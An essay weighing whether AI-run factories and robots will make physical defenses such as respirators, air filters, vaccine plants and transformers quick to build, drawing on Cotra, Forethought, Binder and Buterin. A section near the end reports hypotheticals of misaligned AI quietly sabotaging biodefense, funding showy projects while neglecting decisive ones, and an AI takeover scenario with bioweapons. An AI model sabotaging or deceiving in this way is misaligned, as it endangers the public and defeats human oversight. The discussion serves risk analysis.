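# Will AI-automated manufacturing and construction make physical defenses quick to build?

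## Physical defenses and why they take years to put in place

Some protections against catastrophe are physical objects that have to be made, shipped and set up. They include masks for power station workers during a pandemic, air filters for office buildings, vaccine plants, and spare transformers for a damaged electricity grid. These defenses have usually taken years to arrive in useful numbers. Some AI researchers now expect AI systems to run factories and building sites before long, at first by instructing human workers and later through robots.

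Suppose a health ministry is considering an order for tens of millions of reusable masks, which would take three years to fund, buy and distribute. If AI-run factories could make the same masks in a few months by the early 2030s, the ministry might be better off waiting, since it could spend the money on other things in the meantime and the later masks might be better and cheaper. But the ministry wants the masks as insurance against dangers that AI itself may increase, and those dangers could arrive before the factories do.

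### What counts as a physical defense

A physical defense is a protection made of manufactured goods, equipment or buildings, as opposed to software or advice. Once somebody has written a software patch, a million computers can have it the same day at almost no cost, while the millionth mask takes about as much rubber and shipping as the thousandth. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, used the term "physical defences" in an October 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Her examples were protective equipment and the capacity to make vaccines and drugs quickly. She also discussed cyberdefense, where the AI systems that find a security hole in a program can help to close it.

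The simplest physical defenses are goods that can be stored in a warehouse, such as elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone face masks with replaceable filters. Companies already make them and industrial workers already wear them, so they don't need to be invented. A buyer still has to pay for them, wait for them to arrive, store them, and make sure each wearer gets one that fits.

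Air cleaning means adding equipment to existing buildings, such as finer filters in the ventilation system, free-standing purifiers, or ultraviolet lamps that inactivate germs in the air. The devices are simple, but they have to go into an enormous number of rooms, and each building has its own owner, wiring and maintenance budget. A country could stockpile many lamps and still have very little protection until they are installed.

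A medicine plant protects people only if it makes a product that regulators will let them use. In 2020, when the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines, it ran into a shortage of plants that could make them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that too few facilities could handle the work and that the Army Corps of Engineers was overseeing construction projects to add more. Staff were also short, so officials asked for 16 Defense Department personnel to do quality control at two vaccine sites until the companies could hire their own.

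Heavy equipment is the fourth example. Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel efficiently from the power station to the user. The largest are the size of a building and weigh up to 450 metric tons, according to S&P Global, and skilled engineers physically wind their copper coils. NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, put the wait for a new one at two to four years in its draft *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), up from months as recently as 2020. The wait grew because makers had cut capacity while demand was sluggish, and then demand jumped. Demand for the units that connect power plants to the grid rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported by pv magazine USA (2026). Part of the wait for a physical defense can therefore be time spent behind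 other customers, and that wait is likely to be longest when everybody wants the same thing at once.

### Lead time and its stages

Lead time is the time from the decision to have a defense until enough of it is in place to work. Procurement officials use a narrower measure. DSCA, the US Defense Department agency that manages arms sales to other countries, defines procurement lead time as the months between the start of a purchase and the arrival of the goods in the supply system, and divides it into an administrative part and a production part. For a defense against catastrophe, lead time must also include the time it takes to get goods from the supply system to the people who need them, such as respirators to nurses.

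The lead time also depends on how much of a defense counts as "enough." Americans received the first COVID-19 vaccine shots outside trials on December 14, 2020. By January 31, 2021, according to GAO, companies had released 63.7 million doses, enough for about 32 million people because both authorized vaccines required two doses. GAO gave 70 to 90 percent of a population as the usual threshold for herd immunity, the point at which a community's immunity also protects people who have none. The lead time therefore ended in December if the first shots were enough, but was far from over at the end of January if "enough" meant herd immunity.

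The stages are the same for most physical defenses, though their weight varies.

| Stage | What people do in it | What they normally need before they start |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and funding | Agree on the defense, find the money, sign a contract | The resolve to have it |
| Design | Specify the product, or adapt it to a site | A buyer and a rough budget |
| Testing and approval | Show that it is safe and works; obtain permits | A prototype or a trial batch |
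| Tooling and factory building | Order machines, put up or convert a plant, train its operators | A settled design |
| Production | Make the goods in quantity | A plant, materials and usually an approval |
| Distribution or installation | Ship, store and hand out the goods, or fit them into buildings | Finished goods |
| Training of users | Teach people to wear, run and maintain the thing | A few units to practice on |

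Deciding on and funding a purchase can take surprisingly long, even for ordinary goods. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the US military, spent several years shortening the period before a contract is awarded, and only then turned to the production period after it, as Reece (2019) reported in *New DLA guidance outlines steps for reducing production lead time*. Cotra described grant proposals at Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, passing through two, three or sometimes four layers of approval, and she thought a billion-dollar decision would need a different process that did not yet exist. According to the trade magazine POWER, some transformer brokers deny that there is a real shortage and blame buyers' purchasing habits. Brokers have an interest in saying so, and the measured waits are long whoever is at fault, but a buyer can't tell from a long wait alone whether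 the purchasing or the factory is slow.

Design adds more time for a large transformer than for a respirator that is already on sale. An executive at Hitachi Energy, a large maker of grid equipment, told pv magazine for *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that customers often want transformers built to the specifications of a particular project, and that engineers need training before they can do that work. He also said that the more specialized factory equipment takes two to four years to obtain. Buyers who want more transformers than existing factories can make therefore also have to wait for new factory capacity.

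Materials can hold up production even after a plant is ready. Transformer cores need a special grain-oriented steel that only one U.S. company produces, according to *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* in The National Law Review. Vaccine makers faced milder supply delays. One facility told GAO that supplies that typically shipped within a week before the pandemic were taking 4 to 12 weeks.

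### Which stages can overlap

Some of these stages have to happen in order because the later one uses what the earlier one produces. A purifier must be built before anyone can install it, and a nurse cannot practice with a respirator until at least a few have been made. Other stages happen in order only because people prefer not to spend money until they know the result of the previous stage. Those can overlap if somebody is willing to pay for work that may turn out to be useless.

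Vaccines are the clearest case. According to GAO, developing one normally takes about ten years or longer. The process includes exploratory research, tests in cells and animals, three phases of trials in growing numbers of people, large-scale manufacturing and the regulator's review. In 2020 the first shots came about eleven months after the exploratory work began. Companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time. Some did certain animal studies alongside the human trials, or relied on data from earlier vaccines built on the same basic technology. Companies also began large-scale manufacturing before the trials ended so that doses would be ready on the day of authorization, though that stock would have been wasted if a trial had failed. In some cases the federal government carried the financial risk.

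Every company still collected safety and antibody data from a small number of people before it began large-scale trials. The data behind the two emergency authorizations also included about two months of monitoring for adverse events, which more money could not have shortened.

Any technology that speeds up one stage of a project, including AI, shortens the lead time only while that stage is on the longest chain of dependent stages. In a hypothetical project, a trial takes 12 months, building a factory takes 18 and the production run takes 6. Done one after another, these stages take 36 months. If the buyer starts building the factory on the same day as the trial, production can begin after 18 months and the project takes 24. A faster trial then saves no time, because the factory is still unfinished when the trial ends. Building the factory faster saves time month for month, but only until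 construction takes no longer than the trial.

Heavy equipment leaves less room for doing steps at the same time. Power developers and data center operators compete for production slots at transformer factories, pv magazine USA reported, and a developer who reserves a slot early can plan the site while waiting. But the more a transformer depends on the details of its site, the less of the wait the developer can use this way. Air cleaning allows a different kind of overlap, since crews can work on thousands of buildings at once. Once the devices exist, the limit is likely to be the number of trained installers and willing owners.

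Rob Wiblin asked Cotra in an interview whether some tasks would stay slow however much computing power AI had, because their steps have to happen one after another. She thought this was likely, especially for physical defenses and for political agreements that people have to meet and discuss.

### Dangerous capabilities and the two explosions

An AI system has a dangerous capability if it could help someone cause mass harm, for example by making biological weapons, or could cause such harm itself. The capability counts as dangerous even if nobody has used it that way. Physical defenses reduce the harm that using the capability would do, but they don't remove the capability itself.

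An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that comes from AI doing AI research, with each generation of systems helping to build a more able one. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* by the research group Forethought. Cotra uses "crunch time" for the possibly short period between the automation of AI research and AI that is too powerful to control. She thinks it may last a year or less, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview.

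An industrial explosion is a rapid rise in physical production that comes from machines building more machines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a set of factories that together can make every part the set needs, so no single robot has to copy itself. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), extend this loop to mines, power plants and the chips that train the robots' AI. The complete loop is close to what Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, calls self-sufficient AI, meaning systems that could keep themselves running and growing without human labor.

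Forethought expects an industrial explosion to begin with AI-directed human labor, in which people do physical work while AI systems instruct and coordinate them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones and receive advice in real time. This requires progress only in thinking and planning, so it could come well before capable robots, and it could speed up mask making or lamp fitting without new machines. Forethought expects fully autonomous robot factories to come next, followed by manufacturing by very small machines. Even so, it thinks the industrial explosion would start after the intelligence explosion and run more slowly at first, though it presents its paper as a rough research note.

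### Two views of the same order

One view is that AI, robots and automated factories will cut the lead times of physical defenses from years to months, so most of the work can wait for better tools. Another is that this speed-up will come after AI has already made the threats worse, so work on the slow defenses has to start now for them to be ready in time. Cotra gave some support to both views in the same interview. She said that when the danger comes, robots might make protective equipment much faster than people could, but also that a stockpile of equipment and vaccines "just inherently takes a long lead time" and AI may not be much help with it.

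The two views disagree on four points. The most basic is whether AI can do physical work, either through robots or by directing people. The second is how fast machines can multiply once they can make more machines. The third is how much of a defense's lead time is manufacturing. If contracts, trials and installation take up most of it, even extremely fast factories will leave most of the wait in place. The fourth is whether dangerous capabilities will arrive before automated industry, and by how many months or years.

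## The case that automated industry will make defenses quick to build

Masks, lamps, filters and transformers are made in factories, and construction crews build vaccine plants. Anything that multiplies the output of factories and crews should bring these defenses sooner. How much sooner depends on how large the gain is and how fast it comes. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tried to estimate both in Forethought's paper on the industrial explosion, starting with the gains that need no robots.

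### What better-directed workers could add

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed human labor to raise physical output about tenfold, which could take a few years, according to Forethought's summary of their paper. They multiply three estimates to get twelve, then round to ten. The most productive manual workers produce about twice as much as average ones, and constant AI coaching might bring most workers up to that level. The best-run firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and AI managers might close that gap. The number of manual workers might also double as people who lose office jobs to AI move into physical work.

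The evidence for the worker gain is reasonable. US laborers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies within single firms find that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. The threefold gain for firms looks shakier. Damon Binder, who works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses a much smaller number in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He reports that a US plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He assumes that AI could close only about a third of the spread between plants, because the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error. Some of the disagreement may come from what each figure counts. Binder measures output against all inputs, including machines, and a firm can look far more productive per worker because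 it owns better equipment.

Doubling the number of manual workers doubles output only if the new workers have machines to use. But many machines sit idle for most of the week. A plant that runs one eight-hour shift on weekdays uses its equipment for 40 of the week's 168 hours, so extra workers could run it on evenings, nights and weekends before anyone had to build another plant.

Suppose the full tenfold gain did arrive, and a government ordered 120 million elastomeric respirators from factories that can now make 10 million a month. Without the gain, production would take twelve months. The factories would first need new molds, which in this hypothetical case means six months waiting for a toolmaker with a free slot and two months of cutting and testing. With tenfold output, production would take about five weeks, and the wait for a toolmaker would fall to under three weeks if other customers'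 orders didn't grow. Cutting and testing may not get much faster, because ten toolmakers can't make a single mold ten times as fast as one can. Even if that step still took two months, the total time for tooling and production would fall from twenty months to about four.

Large transformers are slow to build, but the jump in waits since 2020 suggests that most of today's delay comes from waiting behind other customers. Binder leaves transformer backlogs out of his model for this reason, because he wants to measure how long things take to build. A tenfold rise in transformer output would clear the backlog quickly. It would also need far more core steel, which only one US company makes, and better-directed workers can raise its mills' output only so much.

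### Robot factories and a doubling time of about a year

AI can raise output by directing human workers only until they work about as well as people can. Davidson and Hadshar expect demand for more physical work to then bring in robots, and once robots can do every job in the production chain, factories can build more factories. From then on, the useful measure of growth is how long the stock of robots takes to double. The world's stock most recently took six years, but Davidson and Hadshar think self-copying robots could start out doubling in about a year.

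One of their estimates compares what factories are worth with what they produce. US manufacturers held $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value. (The paper prints both figures as billions, which must be a slip, but the ratio is the same.) If all that value went into new factories and machines, manufacturers could reproduce their capital in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the ratio leaves out human labor, which is about half the cost of making physical capital. But automated plants can run day and night, which they think outweighs the labor cost, and better management by AI might cut the time by a further factor of two to four. They settle on a year or less.

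The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual laborer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock works three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that good AI control makes it twice as productive per hour as the average worker. It would then do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it earns that back in five months.

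Davidson and Hadshar don't believe the five-month estimate, because the $100,000 robot price includes only a small charge for the factory. A factory that lasts ten years can spread its cost over ten years of robots. If the number of robots doubles every year, new factories have to earn back their cost in about one year, so the factory charge per robot rises tenfold. Doubling in five months would also require people to build factories in weeks, when they now take one to two years. These corrections move the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human brainwork, perhaps half of the robot's price, brings it back to about a year. They reasonably put less weight on this method than on the capital ratio, since the corrections move the answer by a factor of four. Their appendix ends by calling an initial doubling time on the order of "a few years" likely, which is slower than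 the one-year figure in the main text.

After that, Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up, because robots get cheaper as makers gain experience. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Makers of computer hardware had to double production one to two and a half times before their costs halved, while some chemical makers needed ten doublings. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots will need one to five. If robots need three, and the first doubling takes a year, the number of robots grows eightfold in the first three years, eightfold again in the next year and a half, and eightfold again in the nine months after that.

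In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines would build things and could copy themselves quickly. Davidson and Hadshar compare them to fruit flies, which have brains, can act on what they sense, and double their numbers in days. This stage would come after the robot factories, so it has little bearing on a mask order that a ministry might place this decade.

### Binder's input-output calculation

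The two-year capital ratio covers only manufacturers. A growing robot industry would also have to double the mines, power plants and construction firms that supply it, and some of those need a lot of equipment relative to their output. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, includes the whole supply chain. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and argues that such an AI could run robots too. He then asks how fast an economy could grow with present-day production methods if it no longer needed human workers.

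He uses input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. The latest full set covers 402 industries in 2017. An entry for aluminum smelting might show how much electricity, ore and machining go into the metal, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was off by only a couple of percentage points.

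A made-up economy with 100 identical machines, divided between a steel mill and a workshop, shows how such tables yield a growth rate. Each mill machine makes 20 tons of steel a year. Each workshop machine makes two new machines a year, using 10 tons of steel for each. One mill machine therefore supplies one workshop machine, and the economy grows fastest with 50 of each. In a year, the mill makes 1,000 tons of steel and the workshop turns it into 100 new machines. If 10 old machines wear out, the economy ends the year with 190, a growth rate of 90%.

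Any other split produces fewer machines. With 80 machines in the workshop and 20 in the mill, there is only enough steel for 40 new machines a year. Under the even split, the workshop's 50 machines make 100 a year, enough to double their own number in six months, but they can't keep up that pace unless the mill doubles as well.

Now suppose that each machine needs a human operator and the country has 100 operators. The 90 extra machines would stand idle, so nobody would build them. The workshop would make 10 replacements a year and spend the rest of its time on consumer goods. Binder thinks actual economies are in roughly this position. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of what they reinvest only replaces worn-out equipment. If robots can do the operators' jobs, the mill and the workshop can produce operators too, and growth can compound.

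The same principle works for hundreds of industries, though finding the best split takes algebra. Write *x* for the list of what every industry produces in a year. Some of it, *Ax*, goes into making other goods, as the steel went into the machines. Some of it, *Dx*, replaces worn-out equipment. If every industry grows at rate *g*, a further part, *gBx*, becomes new equipment, where *B* records how much equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output. If people consume nothing, these uses account for everything:

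*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate such an economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it. In the example, the growth rate *g* is 0.9, because 10 of the 100 new machines replace old ones and 90 add to a stock of 100. With continuous compounding, the stock doubles in 0.69 ÷ *g* years, or about nine months. If new machines can start work only at the end of each year, doubling takes about thirteen months. Delays between making a machine and using it slow growth more when the economy is growing faster.

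Binder's main result is that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He adds complications one at a time in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical version. The table converts his growth rates to doubling times in months, and each row includes the complications from the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with downtime for maintenance | Plants never stop |
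|---|---|---|---|
| Free robot and AI labor | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Estimated cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and installation delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns of the table, which assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because materials go into a building gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction. Even with waits of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, Binder found that output doubled in about 18 months if plants ran day and night and the extra mining and energy costs were left out.

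Consumption makes a bigger difference. In his essay, Binder says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. The technical post instead sets the reinvested share using a standard formula for how people weigh present against future consumption, which gives doubling times of 15 to 36 months, depending on how intensively the plants run. Binder considers heavy reinvestment more likely, because countries and companies that consumed too much would fall behind their rivals.

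Robots are a small part of the cost. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. That is right if the robot works around the clock, matches a person hour for hour, and costs nothing to power or control. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to his technical post, and at $200,000 the same calculation gives about nine months. He writes in his essay that even a tenfold rise in the price of robots and chips wouldn't slow growth significantly, but the tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion* show a larger effect. With plants running day and night, tenfold costs lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, though growth is still extremely fast.

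The result doesn't seem specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labor calculation with coarser data for 18 industrial countries, set aside two with unreliable figures, and found an average doubling time of 1.3 years, with Germany slowest at 1.8. The energy source matters more than the country. If a growing economy gave up fossil fuels, he estimates it would take roughly a year and a half to double on solar or nuclear power, even with plants running day and night and no construction delays.

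He also thinks the true rate could be higher, because companies chose today's methods when labor was expensive. In the third part of the series he lets producers change their methods. Companies with no human staff could do without offices and use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Once robots make workers cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of it. These changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. That estimate also removes all regulatory and administrative time and assumes construction at the fastest speeds demonstrated, apart from physical minimums such as the time concrete takes to harden. This is reasonable for estimating what industry could physically do, but a vaccine plant would still need regulatory approval, so its lead time would be longer than the model's.

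### What a doubling economy would do for a defense

Doubling production capacity every year helps most when a defense must be made in very large numbers. If a country can make 10 million respirators a year and wants 100 million, it needs ten years at a constant rate. If its capacity doubles every year, the country makes 10 million in the first year, 20 million in the second and 40 million in the third, and reaches 100 million before the middle of the fourth.

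The case for waiting is stronger than this, because most defenses are small next to industry as a whole and don't require the whole economy to double first. Binder points out that the same machines, materials and robots could build homes as well as factories, and presumably they could make lamps and filters too. Factories have had precise, powerful robot arms for half a century, but switching an arm to a new product was slow because engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great expense. A robot that understands instructions could go from car parts to mask molds with much less preparation. A government that could devote one percent of a large automated industry to respirators might fill a warehouse in weeks, whether the economy was doubling every eight months or every three years.

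On this view, the health ministry with the three-year mask order should wait, and it will know more about the threat by the time it buys. The ministry would still need the automated industry to exist and have spare capacity. Binder himself expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers when the boom begins, which would make physical goods more expensive for a while. A ministry buying in those years would be competing with those investors.

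### Buterin's symmetry argument

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made an argument for fast defenses that doesn't depend on any particular doubling time. He was responding to AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a dominant AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 it kills most people with biological weapons.

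Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the scenario gives one side enormous industrial power while everyone else's defenses stay about where they are today. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can "install a bunch of sensors and lamps and filters in our buildings" by then. Fitting filters is a far smaller job than building that many factories, so anyone who thinks the filters are impossible by 2030 should doubt the factories too.

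Buterin also gives rough, illustrative estimates of how much these measures could slow a disease. Epidemiologists describe how easily a disease spreads by the number of people one case infects, on average, when nobody is immune. He guesses that cleaner air could cut this number fourfold, telling people within hours that they are infected could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it 1.5-fold. Together, the measures would cut it 18-fold if people adopted all three widely. A disease that would have spread from each person to 15 others would then spread to fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. He thinks a high probability that an attack would at least partly fail could deter even an AI that already holds a strong position, so the measures wouldn't have to stop an attack completely.

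An obvious objection is that the argument assumes a second AI. Somebody has to have built it, trust it to work inside millions of buildings, and pay for the lamps. It also needs permission from building owners and regulators to fit filters in apartment blocks, while an AI that has already seized power can put factories on an icecap without asking anyone. Buterin accepts part of this objection. He says defense works only if the dominant AI doesn't control every local security force, can't hack all the defenses at once, and hasn't persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless. He thinks control of local security could go either way, depending on choices made in the next few years. He also agrees that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic to deploy quickly today, but says he is asking what the scenario's own assumptions would allow.

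The size of the lead also matters. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Defenders might manage with a quarter of the leader's industry, since they need much less of it, but they have to finish building before the attack. The symmetry applies only to the threat of an AI with industrial power. Someone who makes a weapon with an AI system's advice needs no robot factories, so that danger could arrive while industry still runs at today's pace. People who expect thinking to be automated before physical work believe it will.

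### Whether possible growth is likely growth

Vasco Grilo raised a more general doubt in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), his Effective Altruism Forum repost of a Forethought interview with Binder. He wrote that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. He didn't develop the point, but it is fair, because input-output tables can show that the supply of steel or machinery doesn't rule out annual doubling, but not whether or when AI will learn to do every job in the chain.

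Binder concedes much of this in his technical post. He writes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right, though he regards that as a claim about technology. His essay argues separately that full automation is likely, mostly because of competition. If one US state banned the robots, builders would move to a neighboring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States held back and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. To show how quickly the gap would open, he compares two countries of equal size that could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces twice as much after two years. He thinks regulation would slow the robots, but that some country would eventually let them in because doing so would make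 it so rich.

Binder's competition argument is a better reason to expect the industrial boom than the defenses. Rivalry gives countries strong reasons to build factories and weapons, but a country doesn't lose markets or territory to rivals because its schools have poor air filters. Governments would still have to decide to spend some of the new output on protection, and to do so in time.

He also argues that if robots could do 19 out of 20 tasks, people could move to the remaining one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced computer chips could plausibly become the main bottleneck because the chip industry is so complex and slow to expand. The commenter doubted, though, that this would prevent a fairly fast explosion. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the equipment to do that,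 but said he hadn't looked into it in detail.

Binder's reply about slow adoption matters most for the defenses. He says the time businesses take to put a new technology to use would at worst delay the explosion, and he calls a few years of delay a rounding error because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether the explosion will ever happen. But if a ministry expects the threat in the early 2030s, a few years of delay could mean that the automated factories come too late to make its masks.

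## The case that the speed-up will come after the danger

The argument for starting now accepts a good deal of the argument for waiting. Someone can believe that robot factories will one day fill a warehouse with masks in weeks and still want the ministry to place its order this year, because people may need the masks before the factories exist. The reasoning goes like this:

1. AI will be able to do most thinking work before it can do most physical work.
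2. The abilities that would make AI dangerous consist mostly of thinking work.
3. So there will be a period in which the threats have grown and the factories have not.
4. Any defense that people need during that period must be in place, or close to it, when the period begins.

How much this should move a ministry depends on how likely that order is and how long the period lasts.

### Why thinking would come before physical work

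Davidson and Hadshar, whose estimates of robot growth support the case for waiting, also give the main reasons for expecting this order. In their Forethought paper, they argue that AI can learn office work more easily because people leave many records of it, such as documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, while data on how people handle physical objects is expensive to collect. Thinking tasks also take place entirely on computers, so AI can do them without dealing with the difficulties of the physical world. And some of the most important thinking tasks, above all AI research, cover a fairly narrow range of work, whereas an automated factory system would have to do everything from mining to machine repair.

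Davidson and Hadshar also expect AI thinking to multiply faster than robots once each works. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies of it immediately, but a company that had perfected a humanoid robot would still need years to make millions of them. When they wrote in 2025, manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If the number doubled every year from 100,000, it would take more than three years to reach one million and nearly seven to reach ten million. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because other kinds of machines would help and companies could convert existing factories to robot production.

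Davidson and Hadshar's other reason is that AI technology improves faster than robot technology. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. Because these gains multiply, what a dollar of AI can do doubles about every eight months. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar guess that efficiency doubles every one to four years. This is a rough guess, but even doubling every year is slower than doubling every eight months.

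The claim that dangerous abilities are mostly thinking work is harder to assess. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that by the early 2030s AI will probably beat the best human experts at any task a person can do remotely from a computer, including virology. But an AI that gives expert advice can't cause a pandemic alone. Somebody would still need materials, equipment and some manual skill, so the difficulty of automating physical work gives people some protection.

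The need for physical work slows attackers less than defenders, because defenders have much more of it to do. An attacker might need to succeed only once, on a small scale, while a defender has to make and distribute tens of millions of masks. AI coaching could also help both sides. A system that can guide a new factory worker through an unfamiliar job may be able to guide a malicious person through one too, unless its developer prevents that.

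### Cotra's version

Cotra said that in crunch time, AI progress that people had expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years might happen in a year or two, or even in six months. Her default length for this period is about 12 months, though she also mentioned two and six years in passing. Wiblin recorded the interview on October 20, 2025, so her forecasts predate most of the AI systems now in use.

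She wants society to use that window to redirect as much AI labor as possible from building better AI to protection, such as finding new germs sooner, developing treatments faster and making more protective equipment. But a three-year project won't fit in a one-year window, so the slow projects have to come earlier. She said that people in crunch time should focus on what they can finish quickly. She also called planning for AI help "not a guarantee" and said that in many cases people should "specialise now" in whatever will be hardest for AI to do later.

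Cotra is considering which work people should do now and which they should leave to AI. She reasons that by crunch time, AI systems will think faster than people and understand the situation better than anyone can today, so a clever plan written now may be of little use then. A warehouse full of respirators would still be useful, so she calls stockpiles a "prime candidate" for early work. But she said only that AI "might" have no great advantage at stockpiling by then, and she gave no figures in the interview to support this judgment about timing.

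She applies the same reasoning to ideas. A proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together takes years to become familiar enough for officials to turn to it in an emergency, so people should start discussing it early. A government may also need time to get used to the idea of ordering a billion dollars' worth of masks.

Cotra advises funders to be ready to spend large sums on AI labor when crunch time comes, because AI may by then do research better than most of the people they currently pay. A foundation following this plan would save money to spend on research then, but start early on physical goods.

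She also worries that AI will be weaker at work where results are slow to appear. AI systems became good at programming partly because a developer can check within moments whether the code runs and use the result to train the system. A reader can judge a short proposal for a new mask almost as quickly. But it takes about a year to find out whether a system can run thousands of people and robots through a year-long production plan. Wiblin imagined an AI that designs the right device, tells people to make ten billion of them, and then turns out to be bad at helping to make them.

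The weakness may not last. Cotra pointed out that in crunch time AI will by definition be very good at AI research, so companies could direct some of that research at the skills AI lacks, including biodefense. They could also train systems on the shorter steps that make up a long plan. But if the only good test is a full year of production, a 12-month window allows only one attempt.

Better AI wouldn't fix every delay caused by people. Cotra described a case in which AI is good enough at certain kinds of manufacturing to transform the supply of protective equipment but still makes bad mistakes at the work of a grantmaking foundation. The foundation's staff might not realize it was time to spend, because they had seen AI fail at their own jobs.

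She still thinks robots would be "a big boon to biodefence" if they exist by then, but she argues for stockpiling because nobody should rely on having them in time.

### Defenses from an AI that people cannot trust

Cotra also worries that AI systems might undermine defenses on purpose, even if they are very good at making things. A misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it works for, might want to keep the option of threatening people with a biological weapon, which would give it a reason to do biodefense work badly. Wiblin had suggested that distrust mattered mainly when people ask AI to help make AI safe. Cotra disagreed, because a system that wanted power would have reasons to weaken any defense that stood in its way. She is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work out of early systems by monitoring and restricting them, but the checking also takes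 time.

This worry is also the main reply to Buterin's claim that a second AI could fit filters as fast as the strongest one could build factories. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo (2025) accepts that a company with a trustworthy AI could deploy countermeasures quickly enough to stop any particular kind of attack, but he doubts that such a company would exist. He expects power to have concentrated in very few hands by then. He also thinks that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months, and that being six months behind is probably fatal.

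Davidson answered that a six-month lag seemed fine, because rolling out physical infrastructure and an AI takeover would probably both take years. This supports Buterin against Kokotajlo, since the second-best AI wouldn't need to keep up month by month. But it also weakens the case for waiting for fast factories, because equipping a country's buildings could then take years even with very capable AI in charge.

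The same discussion covered whether people would notice sabotage. The AI researcher Abram Demski wrote that in the AI 2027 scenario all the best systems are on the same side, so they could fail to produce a crucial defense or produce a poor version of it. Davidson suggested that the company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defenses, have human experts draw up their own fifty, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo replied that a misaligned system could fund plenty of showy projects and neglect only those that would stop it. In his view, some employees would suspect the truth but couldn't convince enough of their colleagues. Davidson agreed that a company was unlikely to go to the trouble of comparing lists, though he remained more hopeful than Kokotajlo.

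Sabotage by AI is a more serious problem for defenses that are hard to check. A laboratory can test a respirator's filter without AI, and a warehouse manager can count boxes. It is much harder to tell whether an AI did its best work on a new vaccine, or whether it steered a government toward the wrong project. Buying proven goods before crunch time avoids the problem, because nobody then has to decide whether to trust an AI to make them.

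### What people can leave to later AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask more generally which problems people should leave for later, more capable AI. They answer a skeptic who thinks nearly all of them can wait. The skeptic expects superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) either to be misaligned and take over, making other preparations useless, or to be trustworthy and solve the remaining problems itself.

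They agree that waiting is often right. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching for drug candidates by hand today has limited value, because it helps only until better AI tools arrive and soon find far more. They also expect nanotechnology to come late, so they see little reason to prepare for it now beyond having a few people develop expertise.

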